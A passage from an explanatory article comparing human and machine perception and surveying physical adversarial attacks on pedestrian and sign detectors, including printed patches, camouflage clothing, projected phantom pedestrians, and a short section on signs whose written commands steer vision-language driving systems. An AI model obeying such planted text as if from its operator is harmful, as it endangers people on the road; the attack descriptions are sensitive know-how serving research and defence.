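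The 17 uninvolved classifiers give a cleaner comparison because nothing forced their agreement towards 50%. They should be compared with the 81.3% agreement between two individuals, since a majority vote averages out individual quirks and is easier to match. The classifiers' agreement was 67.3%, which is 14 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0). Two robust classifiers disagreed on all of these images, so 67.3% is not an estimate of agreement on ordinary photographs.

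Among the 17 classifiers, those with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people significantly more often, though a sample this small could easily miss a modest relationship. Still, a plausible reason for the result is that training on attacked images controls what a classifier does close to natural photographs, and these images are farther away.

### Do people and networks make the same mistakes?

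Images designed to expose a network's weaknesses show how badly it can differ from people. To learn how similar the two are on other images, researchers can compare their errors image by image. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) does this with a measure called *error consistency*.

Suppose a person and a detector look at the same 100 pictures of crossings. The person is right about 90 and the detector about 80. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the time and both wrong 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of the time. The expected overlap, c_exp, is the sum, 0.74. Error consistency, κ, measures how far the observed overlap, c_obs, goes beyond this:

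κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A value of 0 means the overlap is what chance would produce, and 1 means both are right and wrong on exactly the same pictures. The table lists three detectors with the same accuracy.

| | Both right | Only person right | Only detector right | Both wrong | c_obs | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector 1 | 72 | 18 | 8 | 2 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Detector 2 | 76 | 14 | 4 | 6 | 0.82 | 0.31 |
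| Detector 3 | 80 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.62 |

Detector 3 has the most human-like errors because it misses everything the person misses, which also makes it the worst backup for that person. Automatic braking matters most when the driver has failed to notice someone. Of the 10 pedestrians the person misses, detector 1 would detect 8 and detector 3 would detect none. Low error consistency is therefore not a fault in itself, but it becomes dangerous when a driver relies on the system or a pedestrian assumes that a car will react to whatever a driver would see.

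Geirhos and colleagues computed κ for 1,280 images from the 2019 test of shape against texture. On average, κ was 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50. AlexNet, from 2012, scored slightly higher with people, at 0.080. CORnet-S is modelled on the primate visual system, but its errors matched ResNet-50's (0.711) far more closely than people's (0.066). These images are deliberately misleading, but κ between people and networks was also close to zero for line drawings.

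Newer networks do better in some conditions. In March 2026, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, compared 31 networks with people on images that had been blurred, faded, covered in noise or distorted in other ways. The usual settings for these distortions aren't comparable, since nobody can say how much blur equals a given loss of contrast. The study therefore ranked each condition by how much it hurt people:

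Δ = (mean score on distorted images − mean score on undistorted images) / s

The score is ln(a/(1 − a)), where a is a person's accuracy, and s is the standard deviation of the scores on undistorted images. Those scores averaged 2.14, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 89%, and s was 0.28. A distortion that lowered accuracy to 70% would have a score of 0.85, so Δ would be (0.85 − 2.14)/0.28, or about −4.6.

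The conditions fell into four groups by difficulty. In the hardest group, people were guessing, so comparing their errors with the models' was not useful. In the two middle groups, convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers under moderate distortion, but less human-like errors under severe distortion. For strong blur and noise, the κ between convolutional networks and people approached zero. Models trained on images together with text were the most consistently human-like, but no model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other.

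If detectors behave similarly, comparing them with people in light fog would be a poor way to predict how they compare in heavy fog. The 31 networks were image classifiers and fairly old vision-language models such as CLIP and BLIP, so larger current models may have narrowed the gap with people.

κ also ignores which mistake each side makes. If a person calls a blurred bear a dog and a network calls it a boat, κ counts this as agreement because both are wrong. Xu and colleagues therefore also checked how often the two chose the same wrong label. Under moderate distortion, several models came close to the human level on this measure, which suggests that some misleading details fool both.

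### Which objects matter

People and a model may agree about what objects are in a picture but not about which ones matter. Wen, Madinei and Eckstein tested this in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (May 2026) with 307 photographs of everyday scenes. They used an image-editing model to remove one object at a time, which gave 1,306 edited versions. People and 19 vision-language models described the scenes, and no person saw more than one version of the same scene.

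A program converted each description into a list of numbers and measured how similar the descriptions from before the edit were to those from after it. An object's importance is 1 minus the average similarity. If the average similarity is 0.9 when a dog is removed and 0.6 when its owner is removed, the dog's importance is 0.1 and the owner's is 0.4.

Two groups of five people agreed on the most important object in 73% of scenes. The models matched the first group in 57–65% of scenes. Random choice would give about 25%, since each scene had three to six candidate objects. In one scene, people's descriptions changed most when a fishing rod disappeared, because what had looked like fishing equipment now looked like rubbish. All 19 models missed the rod's importance, and a white bird that took up more of the picture affected their descriptions more.

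The models' descriptions depended more than people's on an object's size, its closeness to the centre and its contrast with the surroundings, and less on whether the object was a person. Of these four differences, only the models' reliance on size significantly predicted how far each model fell short of people. The differences are worrying for pedestrian detection because a pedestrian far down a dark road is small, often off-centre and low in contrast. However, descriptions may not reflect what a model detects. A model may register a person and not mention them, or keep mentioning a person after the edit has removed them, and Wen and colleagues couldn't tell which explained their result.

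### People are swayed too

Adversarial images can also affect people, although all these comparisons treat human perception as stable. In 2018, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues showed people images altered to fool several networks at once, each for less than a tenth of a second. People made more errors on these than on control images, in which the same alteration was upside down. The effect was much weaker than in the networks. A driver who glances at a crossing also has little time, though usually more than the participants had.

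In 2019, Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone showed people images that look like noise or abstract patterns but that networks classify with high confidence, and asked them to guess which of two labels the network had chosen. 98% of participants picked the network's label more often than chance. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because someone who picks the network's label for 26 of 48 images counts the same as someone who picks it for all 48. Participants were also guessing a machine's answer, which is a different task from saying what they saw. Marin Dujmović, Gaurav Malhotra and Jeffrey Bowers reanalysed the data in 2020 and ran new experiments. They found that agreement between people and networks was weak, varied widely between images, and disappeared for some kinds of adversarial image.

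The best evidence for a shared sensitivity comes from Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues in 2023. They made two altered versions of a photograph, each designed to push networks towards a different class, and asked people, with no time limit, which looked more like, say, a cat. People chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels out of 255. The preference was small at that strength, and a person who finds one picture of a vase very slightly more cat-like still calls it a vase, so the image remains a sensitivity-based adversarial example.

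Subtle image changes affect people more when they are computed from networks trained on attacked images than from other networks. Tausani and colleagues cite experiments in which such changes made objects harder for people to recognise, and others in which the changes made objects easier to recognise.

The methods are also unbalanced, because researchers can run thousands of images through a network to find its worst errors but can't do the same to a person. Reznik and colleagues note that individuals may have peculiar weaknesses that nobody has found. The comparison between the participants and the 17 uninvolved classifiers largely avoids this objection, because the search targeted neither group.

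### From single objects to moving traffic

None of these experiments tested people and a pedestrian detector on the same road scenes. In most, the task was to name the category of the main object in a still picture. Wen and colleagues used fuller scenes but asked for descriptions. On the road, a detector has to find every person in view in every frame, while drivers see movement and already expect people at a crossing.

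A more direct test could show drivers short clips from a windscreen camera, stop each clip while there was still time to brake, and ask whether anyone was in the car's path. Researchers could run the detector on the same clips and compute κ. The comparison would be difficult because drivers and the detector should both rarely be wrong. If each missed 1% of pedestrians independently, they would both miss the same one about once in 10,000 clips, far too rarely to tell whether they shared more errors than expected by chance. With night-time clips hard enough for each to miss 20%, 10,000 clips would give about 400 shared misses, but the result would apply only to roads that dark.

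## Physical attacks: hidden pedestrians and false ones

An attacker can change what a car's camera records without breaking into the car's software. Someone can wear or carry a printed pattern that lowers the score a detector gives them. People still see a person, so this attack exploits the detector's sensitivity to a pattern that people ignore. An attacker can also put a flat picture of a pedestrian or a road sign in the camera's view. Most people would notice that it isn't the real thing, but a detector may give the same answer for both, and this attack exploits the detector's invariance to that difference. Researchers have made both kinds of attack work in the physical world, though usually in conditions much easier than traffic.

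### What a printed pattern has to survive

A pattern on a shirt has to pass through a printer and a camera before it reaches the network, unlike the noise that hid pedestrians from FCN-8s. Printers can't reproduce every colour on a screen. The pattern looks smaller from farther away and narrower when the wearer turns. Its colours differ between sunlight and street lighting, and it bends with the cloth. A pattern optimised on a single picture may depend on details that a crease would destroy.

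In 2018, Anish Athalye and colleagues described a way round this, which they named *expectation over transformation*. The program simulates many conditions and looks for a pattern that works well on average across them. Let p be the pattern, t₁ to t_N the simulated conditions, and s(p, t) the detector's score for the wearer under condition t. The program minimises

[s(p, t₁) + s(p, t₂) + … + s(p, t_N)] / N

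Suppose there are three conditions and three candidate patterns, with these invented scores:

| | Facing the camera | Turned to the side | Cloth folded | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern 1 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Pattern 2 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Pattern 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.35 |

A program that used only the first view might select pattern 1, which fails as soon as the wearer turns. Averaging the scores ranks pattern 2 above pattern 1, and pattern 2 hides the wearer in all three conditions if the detector discards boxes that score below 0.5. But pattern 3 has an even lower average, although the detector easily finds its wearer whenever the cloth folds. An attack with a low average score can therefore still fail at some point during a car's approach, as conditions change.

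The first well-known physical attack on a driving task targeted road signs, which are flat and rigid. In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on a real stop sign so that a classifier misread it as a different sign, including in video filmed from a moving car. In 2019, Simen Thys, Wiebe Van Ranst and Toon Goedemé attacked person detection with a printed patch on cardboard that a person held in front of their body. In 2020, Kaidi Xu and colleagues printed a pattern on a T-shirt and added a model of how cloth deforms to the simulated conditions.

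### The problem of distance

Such patterns generally worked at close range but failed at medium to long distances, where cars need to detect pedestrians to have room to brake. In *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) argue that these failures made the threat to cars look smaller than it is. They blame the failures mainly on the simulations, most of which represented a distant pattern by just shrinking its image.

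Real distance changes a picture in other ways too. Air scatters some of the light from an object and adds light from the sky, so the colour that reaches the camera is approximately

k × (object's colour) + (1 − k) × (sky's colour)

where k falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance grows. If k is 0.9, a dark patch with a brightness of 0.2 under a sky of 0.8 appears as 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. The camera also blurs the light before recording it, and each point on its sensor averages over a small area. Black and white squares smaller than that area come out as uniform grey. Finally, the camera's software sharpens the picture and adjusts its contrast.

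Cheng and colleagues built a simulation of these effects and fitted it to photographs of printed images taken from 4 to 40 metres away. The simulation's error stayed at about 0.11 at every distance, while the error from simple shrinking rose from about 0.11 to 0.16.

A second difficulty, exposed by better simulation, was that the coarse shapes that worked best at long range differed from those that worked best nearby. Only a pattern's coarse shapes remain visible from far away, so Cheng and colleagues reserved them for long range and relied on fine detail at short range.

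Volunteers then held printed sheets, 72 by 50 cm, at seven distances from 3.5 to 41 metres. Beyond 41 metres, the detectors became unreliable even without an attack. The researchers took about 30 phone photographs at each distance and repeated the test with three people in three places. They defined the *attack success rate* as the share of people in the photographs for whom YOLOv5 produced no correct box. A box counted as correct if it had a confidence of at least 0.5 and an overlap of at least 0.5 with the true box around the person.

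| Printed sheet | Average success rate, 3.5–41 m |
|---|---|
| Random coloured blocks | 5% |
| Pattern made with the T-shirt method | 22% |
| Same method, simulated variation 3 times stronger | 10% |
| Same method, simulated variation 10 times stronger | 8% |
| Realistic simulation of distance | 65% |
| Realistic simulation, with coarse and fine detail separated | 74% |

Averaging over more extreme variations in colour and noise made the attack weaker, presumably because optimising for conditions that never occurred made it less effective in realistic ones. Most of the improvement came from simulating realistic conditions.

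Clothing with the new pattern did about as well as the sheet, with an average success rate of 76% from the front and back and 61% from the side. Ordinary clothing scored close to zero. These are strong results for a printed pattern, but Cheng and colleagues used phone cameras and publicly available detectors and did not test a car.

### Patterns published in 2026

Many earlier attacks lowered only the detector's confidence score. A detector also computes the position of each box and removes boxes that overlap too much. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes TriPatch, an attack designed to disrupt all three steps. Its objective sums the confidence of the "person" boxes, their overlap with the real person, and a penalty for pairs of high-scoring boxes.

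The reasoning behind that last penalty is doubtful. Yan and colleagues say it makes boxes more likely to delete one another during non-maximum suppression. For each pair, the penalty is the product of the two confidence scores and

ln(1 + e^(overlap − limit))

With a limit of 0.5, this factor is about 0.85 for an overlap of 0.8 and 0.55 for an overlap of 0.2. Minimising it therefore pushes the boxes apart, which makes non-maximum suppression less likely to remove one of them. Non-maximum suppression always keeps the highest-scoring box, so it can't make a person disappear by itself. The penalty may still help the attack by lowering the two confidence scores. Yan and colleagues found that removing any of the three parts weakened the attack.

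On a standard set of pedestrian photographs, TriPatch reduced YOLOv9's mean average precision to 7%, with the detector's output on unaltered photographs counted as 100%. The 2019 cardboard patch reduced it to 16%. For Faster R-CNN, the figures were 28% and 39%. In these tests, a program pasted the patches into existing photographs. The physical trials measured success only at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres from the camera, with the wearer turned by at most 30 degrees. A car at 50 km/h covers 1.5 metres in about a tenth of a second, so these trials are almost irrelevant to driving.

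Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, tried to make a patch that would also work on detectors it wasn't made for. Their method, AdvAD, optimises one patch against YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together and adjusts how much weight each detector gets. They pasted the patch onto all kinds of objects in a large photograph collection, and the mean average precision across three detectors fell to 28%. A plain grey patch left it at 54%, and the best earlier patch they tested lowered it to 32%.

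Only one of the three detectors, SSD, was not used to make the patch. The patch lowered SSD's score to 32%, a modest improvement on the 37% achieved by the best earlier patch. Removing the adjustable weights changed the scores by less than half a percentage point. Zhu and colleagues also put patches on trucks in a driving simulator and photographed printed ones in real scenes, but they give only example pictures of the results, without success rates. AdvAD is therefore reasonable evidence that a patch can affect several detectors, but it is weak evidence about pedestrians on a road.

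People easily notice bright, abstract patterns, so in *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the colours of military camouflage to try to make clothing that hides a person from a drone's detector and also blends into the surroundings. In simulated images, Faster R-CNN missed 93% of people wearing a pattern designed to fool it. The rate fell to 59% when the pattern was designed without simulating changes in the wearer's size. The researchers also used a drone to film a person in printed clothes.

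They measured how natural the pattern looked by comparing its colours with the background. The similarity was 75%, up from 64% without the camouflage objective, but they didn't ask people whether they could see the wearer. If people looking at an image can't find the wearer either, the human label may become "no person", and the detector's miss would no longer count as a sensitivity-based error. On a road, such clothing could hide a pedestrian from both the driver and the detector.

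### Hiding from roadside cameras

*AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how a worn pattern performs when its wearer moves. The attack targets the cameras that authorities mount above roads to monitor traffic. A program that follows people through a video can often keep track of someone despite a single missed frame, so the attack is designed to cause long runs of misses. Its objective penalises a detection more heavily when that detection ends a long run. In the simulation, the pattern covers about 85% of the body of a moving three-dimensional figure.

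For the physical tests, Huang and colleagues mounted a surveillance camera 3 metres high indoors and 5 metres high outdoors. In one set of 525 real images, the confidence that a small version of YOLOv5 gave to the wearer fell below 0.5 in 392 (74.7%, which they report as 74.8%). The average confidence fell from 84% to 39%. Their higher figure of 89.7% comes from what they describe as a simulation, run against the much older YOLOv2.

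The result depended heavily on what the wearer was doing. The detector found people in ordinary clothing 100% of the time in all six kinds of movement, but it found people in the patterned clothing much less often:

| Movement | Wearer still detected |
|---|---|
| Sneaking | 8% |
| Standing | 9% |
| Running | 16% |
| Turning round | 18% |
| Swinging the arms | 29% |
| Walking | 36% |

The attack worked worst when the person was walking, which is what pedestrians on a crossing mostly do. Huang and colleagues think that moving limbs cover parts of the pattern and expose more of the body's shape. Even so, the detector found a walking person in only 36% of images, so it had lost most of its usefulness. The effect on a car depends on how its software handles a person detected in only some images.

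### What counts as success

The success rates in these papers aren't comparable, because they depend on what the researchers counted as a miss. Huang and colleagues counted a detection as a miss if the box overlapped too little with the person, and they tried several limits. For a plain white pattern, which isn't an attack, the "attack success rate" against YOLOv2 was 17% when a correct box needed an overlap of 0.5, but 99% when it needed 0.9. The detector was finding most of these people but drawing slightly inaccurate boxes around them.

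Detectors also miss people without any attack. In simulated images of a sunny day, the detector failed to find 6% of people in ordinary clothing, and on a clear night it failed to find 31%. With a pattern made against YOLOv2, the failures rose to 42% and 79%. A fairer measure would count only the people whom the detector would otherwise have found. If a is the failure rate with the pattern and b the rate without it, the share hidden by the pattern is approximately

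(a − b) / (1 − b)

This gives 38% for the sunny day and 70% for the clear night. The formula assumes that the pattern never helps the detector find a person it would otherwise have missed, which may not be quite true. By either measure, the attack was much stronger at night.

Mean average precision is even harder to translate into danger. Both missed people and false boxes lower it, and Zhu and colleagues averaged it over every class of object. A fall from 54% to 28% therefore doesn't mean that the detector stopped detecting about half of the pedestrians.

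All these measures also treat each image separately, so attacks with the same success rate can differ greatly in how likely they are to hide a pedestrian for many frames in a row. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 75% of frames during an approach. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the pedestrian in ten frames in a row would be 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. If the misses all occurred together because the person's posture and distance changed slowly, the chance could be close to 75%.

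### What an attacker needs to know

In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has a complete copy of the target network, which makes it easiest to optimise a pattern against it. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker doesn't have the target network, so they usually optimise the pattern against a different one and hope it also works on the target. Carmakers don't normally publish their detectors, so the seriousness of the threat depends largely on how well patterns transfer from one network to another.

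The table shows how well patterns worked on the detectors used to make them and on other detectors. The tests used different images and definitions, so results can be compared only within a row.

| Pattern | Made against | Images | Success on those detectors | Success on other detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | YOLOv5 | real | 74% | 26–63% |
| Cheng and colleagues | two versions of Mask R-CNN | real | 71–74% | 75–87% |
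| Yan and colleagues, VFACamou | Faster R-CNN | simulated | 93% | 40–96% |
| Yan and colleagues, VFACamou | YOLOv8 | simulated | 67% | 14–79% |

In Cheng and colleagues' test, patterns transferred much better when they were optimised against two networks instead of one. This fits Nakkiran's finding about the quirks of single networks, because a pattern that has to fool two networks can't rely on quirks that only one of them has.

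The AdvSerial results on transfer are hard to interpret. In one comparison, patterns made against YOLO detectors had success rates of 4–30% on Faster R-CNN. In another, a pattern made against YOLOv2 reached 77–79% on Faster R-CNN at the usual overlap limits. Huang and colleagues don't explain the difference. YOLOv12, the newest detector they tried, still found 92% of people wearing the YOLOv2 pattern.

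TriPatch has a similar problem. Yan and colleagues describe a black-box attacker, but their main comparison with earlier patches tests each patch on the detector it was made against. They also tested every patch on every detector, but the column headings in their results contradict the text about which detector was the target. If the headings are right, a patch made against YOLOv2 fooled Faster R-CNN far better than a patch made against Faster R-CNN did. The text is more plausible. If it is right, YOLOv2 is easy to fool with almost any of the patches, while Faster R-CNN is harder to fool with all of them.

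Huang and colleagues attacked detectors that had all been trained on the same public photograph collection. These detectors may well share more weaknesses with one another than with a carmaker's network, which is trained on the company's own driving footage. Good transfer between public detectors is therefore a reason to test the patterns on production cars, but we can't infer from it how often they would work there.

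### Projected pedestrians

An attacker who wants a detector to detect a person who isn't there may not need to know anything about the network. A picture of a person can be enough, because the network learned what people look like from pictures.

In *Phantom of the ADAS* (advanced driver-assistance systems), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested this on the Tesla Model X, with two generations of its driving computer, and on the Mobileye 630, a commercial device that warns the driver but doesn't control the car. When the researchers projected a figure of a pedestrian onto the road, Tesla's Autopilot braked. A projected road sign caused false notifications from the Mobileye device.

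A projected pedestrian has no depth. As a car approaches, a real person's outline shifts against the background, while a figure projected on the road stays fixed to the asphalt. The texture of the road may show through the figure, the light on it may not match the rest of the scene, and it may appear where nobody would stand. Nassi and colleagues built their proposed defence around four cues: light, context, surface and depth. People can use all of these cues, but the tested systems reacted as though they made no difference. The Model X also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which could in principle have detected that nothing solid was there.

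This is an invariance-based error, like the one the two-spheres test illustrated. In JNS's *Israeli cyber experts manage to fool autonomous vehicle systems with phantom images*, Ben Nassi says that detectors are "not trained to distinguish between real and fake objects" and calls this a fundamental flaw rather than a coding error.

The experiment shows that the whole system failed to reject the projection, but it can't show whether the cause was the network or a cautious rule applied after it. Engineers might deliberately have the car brake for anything that looks like a person, even when another sensor disagrees, because missing a real pedestrian is usually worse than stopping for a projected one.

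The researchers also inserted road signs into the video on a digital billboard. Schneier on Security's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* quotes a report that a sign shown for 0.42 seconds reliably fooled the Tesla, and that an eighth of a second was enough for the Mobileye device. These times are for the billboard signs, not the projected pedestrian. A camera recording 20 frames a second would capture about eight frames of the sign in the Tesla test and two or three in the Mobileye test. The researchers wrote a program to find the parts of the video that people were least likely to look at, so that drivers would be less likely to notice the sign.

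People can recognise a sign flashed for an eighth of a second if they are looking at it, but a driver watching the road may never look at the billboard. The billboard attack therefore relies partly on where people direct their attention, whereas the projected pedestrian would look wrong to a driver who stared at it.

A later paper, *bAdvertisement* (2022), describes how an attacker could hide a traffic sign in an advertisement at the printing house, without needing a screen or projector. A Mobileye 630 PRO in a test car mistook the printed advertisement for a real sign. In further experiments, the device ignored a sign's colour and surroundings when detecting it. The paper also shows one Tesla system mistaking a Burger King sign for a stop sign and another mistaking the moon for a yellow traffic light, with no attacker involved.

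These tests are four to six years old, and newer cars have different hardware and software. The tests are good evidence that systems on public roads had this weakness, but not that a car bought in 2026 has it.

### Signs that give orders

Some experimental driving systems use vision-language models, which can read text in a scene, so attackers can also use text to mislead them. In 2025, Luis Burbano and colleagues described an attack called CHAI, which puts misleading commands on signs in front of robots, drones and driving systems controlled by such models. A model may follow the command as though it came from its operator.

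A driver can read the same sign, but would still wait if a sheet of paper taped to a lamp post said "proceed" while people were crossing. The text changes the model's answer but not the driver's, so this is a sensitivity-based error. It differs from the patterned shirt because both the driver and the model can read what the attacker has written, but only the model treats it as having authority.

The red phrases in Rosenfeld and colleagues' test exploited a related weakness. But that test used ordinary questions about pictures, so it doesn't measure how often a car would obey a sign. This attack doesn't apply to a conventional pedestrian detector, which only produces boxes and can't follow written instructions.

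### Motives, bystanders and real incidents

Bystanders would notice some of these attacks more easily than others. A sheet 72 cm tall held in front of the chest is hard to miss, and so is a loud pattern covering most of the body, though an onlooker might take the clothing for fashion. A projected figure is visible to everyone nearby while the projector is on. An altered billboard could return to its normal advertisement within half a second and leave little evidence. A printed advertisement stays in place, but few people would suspect it was an attack.

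The two attacks also endanger different people. Someone who wears a pattern to hide from cars mainly endangers themselves, so an attacker has little reason to use one. Most research on such clothing is aimed at other systems, such as surveillance cameras and military drones. A more plausible danger is that someone wears the clothing to avoid surveillance and then crosses a street, where the pattern might also affect the detector in an approaching car. A projected pedestrian endangers the people in the car and in any vehicle close behind it, while the attacker can stand well away from the road.

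None of this work documents malicious use on public roads. In an early version of their phantom paper, posted that January, Nassi, Nassi and colleagues (2020) noted that comparable attacks proposed by researchers had "not yet been encountered in the wild". They explained that the attacks known until then risked exposing the attacker's identity, and warned that projections would lower that risk. The later papers describe only experiments.

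This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. A driver whose car brakes for a projection may blame a faulty sensor, and a car that fails to detect a person in a patterned shirt may look like any other car that failed to brake. Investigators could tell the difference only if the car had saved its camera images and someone thought to examine them.

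## From a wrong detection to the car's behaviour

Before a car's software applies the brakes, it follows each detected object from frame to frame, compares the camera's results with those of any other sensors, predicts where the object will go, and plans the car's path and speed. Each of these steps can correct a detection error or make it worse. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri point out in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* that a perception error usually affects later steps, because they use the output of perception with little or no human supervision.

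| Step | What can correct an error | What can make it worse |
|---|---|---|
| Single frame | The next frame shows the person from a slightly different distance and angle | The pattern, posture or lighting that caused the miss persists |
| Tracking | A track survives a few missed frames | A new track needs several detections in a row |
| Combining sensors | Another sensor detects the body that the camera missed | The software trusts the sensor that is wrong |
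| Prediction | Movement over several frames shows that the person is heading for the car's lane | A wrong class leads to wrong assumptions about movement |
| Planning | The car slows down for anything uncertain | The car waits for confirmation to avoid false alarms |
| Braking | Hard braking makes up for some lost time | High speed or a wet road uses up the margin |

### How many frames a car can afford to miss

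Suppose a car is travelling at 40 km/h, or 11.1 m/s, and its camera records 30 frames a second. The car covers 0.37 m per frame. If it brakes at 1 g (9.81 m/s², roughly the limit for good tyres on a dry road), it stops in

v² / 2a = 11.1² / (2 × 9.81) ≈ 6.3 m

Suppose also that a pedestrian first becomes visible at 25 m, ADAC's figure for dark clothing at night. The car then has 25 − 6.3 = 18.7 m in which to detect the pedestrian, which it covers in 1.7 seconds, or about 50 frames. The detector would have to miss the pedestrian in all of these frames before it was too late to stop.

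This estimate is generous because it assumes that one detection is enough to trigger full braking, that the brakes reach full force at once, and that the pedestrian is in the car's path the whole time. Someone who steps out from behind a van 12 m ahead leaves only 15 frames. The 25 m figure is also for human eyes, and a camera may do better or worse.

The next table shows how the margin shrinks with gentler braking and with a delay of half a second between detection and braking.

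| Deceleration | Distance to stop | Frames to spare, no delay | Frames to spare, 0.5 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 m/s² (1 g) | 6.3 m | 50 | 35 |
| 6.0 m/s² | 10.3 m | 39 | 24 |
| 3.4 m/s² | 18.2 m | 18 | 3 |

Speed matters even more, because the stopping distance grows with the square of the speed and the car covers more ground per frame. At 60 km/h, braking at 1 g with no delay, only 19 frames remain.

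"Too late" here means too late to stop before hitting the pedestrian. A car travelling at 40 km/h that starts braking at 1 g when it is 3 m from the pedestrian still hits them, but at 29 km/h.

### Tracking

A tracker links the boxes that belong to the same person in successive frames. Many trackers start a track only after detecting an object in H consecutive frames, and delete it only after R consecutive misses. Baidu's Apollo driving software uses H = 4 and R = 6. Another open system, Autoware.AI, uses 3 and 5, and one research design uses 4 and 40.

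A high R helps the car keep tracking a pedestrian it has already detected. With R at 40 and 30 frames a second, a track lasts through 1.3 seconds of missed detections. But H can prevent a track from starting when the detector finds a pedestrian only now and then. Suppose it finds someone in 36% of frames, as a surveillance detector did for a walking person in the AdvSerial pattern, and that the frames are independent. Over 50 frames, it will almost certainly find the person at least once, but the chance of four detections in a row is only about 42%, so no track would start in most of the car's approaches to the pedestrian.

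Engineers have a good reason for the rule. Without it, every lamp post that briefly looked like a person could make the car brake.

### Hidden stop signs in a simulator

Most papers on physical attacks report how often the detector failed, but not what the rest of the driving system did afterwards. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) asked whether attacks that hide objects would make a complete driving system break traffic rules.

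The researchers took five published combinations of attack and detector for hiding stop signs, and printed the signs at full size. They filmed each sign from the road at distances from 45 m down to 4 m, and measured how often the detector missed it in each of nine distance ranges. Then they ran a driving simulator that randomly dropped detections at the miss rate for each range. If the detector had missed the sign in 60% of frames, for example, the simulator dropped 60% of the detections in that range. The simulated car had a tracker, Apollo's planner and a standard speed controller. It approached the sign at 25, 30 and 35 mph (40, 48 and 56 km/h), ten times at each speed.

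In tests of the detectors alone, the attacks hid the sign in 5% to 71% of frames, with an average of 45%. In the simulator, none of the attacks made the car run a stop sign.

The attacks mostly worked at distances where they didn't affect whether the car stopped in time. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 m to stop. One attack on YOLOv3 had an average success rate of 53%, but at 15 to 20 m the detector still found the sign in 90% of frames, so the car was already tracking the sign when it had to brake.

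The highest success rate was 71%, against YOLOv2, but the attack added only about five percentage points of that. YOLOv2 never detected a sign beyond 20 m, altered or not, and the same measure gives the unaltered sign a "success rate" of about 66%.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks in two ways. First, they optimised only for the distances that matter, from where the detector first finds the object to where the car must brake. Second, they changed how often the optimisation program practised on each apparent size. Earlier attacks treated all sizes as equally common. For an object of real size L at distance D, a camera with focal length f records an image of size s = Lf/D. At a constant speed v and η frames a second, the number of frames per unit of image size is

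ηLf / (v s²)

A car therefore records far more frames in which the object is small. A pedestrian who appears 40 pixels tall at 40 m appears 80 pixels tall at 20 m and 160 pixels tall at 10 m. The car from the timing example records 54 frames between 40 m and 20 m but only 27 between 20 m and 10 m, which is a quarter as many frames per pixel of growth.

With both changes, the car ran the stop sign in about 70% of runs. The redesigned attack on YOLOv5 hid the sign in only 62% of frames on average, yet at 35 mph it caused a violation in all ten runs. So an average over frames can understate the effect on the car as well as overstate it.

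Braking strength also changed the result. At 35 mph, the original attack on YOLOv5 caused no violations when the car could brake at 6.0 m/s². With gentler braking at 3.4 m/s², it caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. Gentler braking lengthens the stopping distance at that speed from about 20 m to 36 m, so the car has to react in the region where the attack works well.

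### The same test with pedestrians

The finding that published attacks had no effect applies only to stop signs. Wang and colleagues also tested the patterned T-shirt from 2020, and even the original version caused many simulated collisions. Each figure below comes from ten runs.

| Speed | Detector | Collisions, original pattern | Collisions, redesigned pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (40 km/h) | YOLOv2 | 20% | 50% |
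| 25 mph | YOLOv3 | 0% | 50% |
| 25 mph | YOLOv5 | 0% | 70% |
| 30 mph (48 km/h) | YOLOv2 | 100% | 100% |
| 30 mph | YOLOv3 | 50% | 100% |
| 30 mph | YOLOv5 | 10% | 80% |
| 35 mph (56 km/h) | YOLOv2 | 100% | 100% |
| 35 mph | YOLOv3 | 80% | 100% |
| 35 mph | YOLOv5 | 60% | 90% |
| Average | | 47% | 82% |

The timing calculation predicts this rise with speed. But the table has no results for someone in an ordinary shirt, so some of these collisions might have happened without the pattern. This is most likely for YOLOv2, which is old and weak at long range.

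The simulation dropped detections independently, but real misses tend to come in runs, and a tracker deletes a track after a long run of misses. This would make the attack more dangerous than it was in the simulation. But the attackers had full copies of the detectors, and the simulated car relied on its camera alone. Those conditions would make the simulation overstate the danger.

### Hidden signs and real cars

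The same group's next study used real cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from 2023 and 2024 against three published methods of hiding signs from detection. They agreed with the manufacturers not to say exactly which models. They made two versions of each attack, one for each of two public detectors, without knowledge of the cars' own software. One car recognised both stop signs and speed limits, and the other three recognised one or the other. This gave 30 combinations of car, sign and attack version, and they ran each three times.

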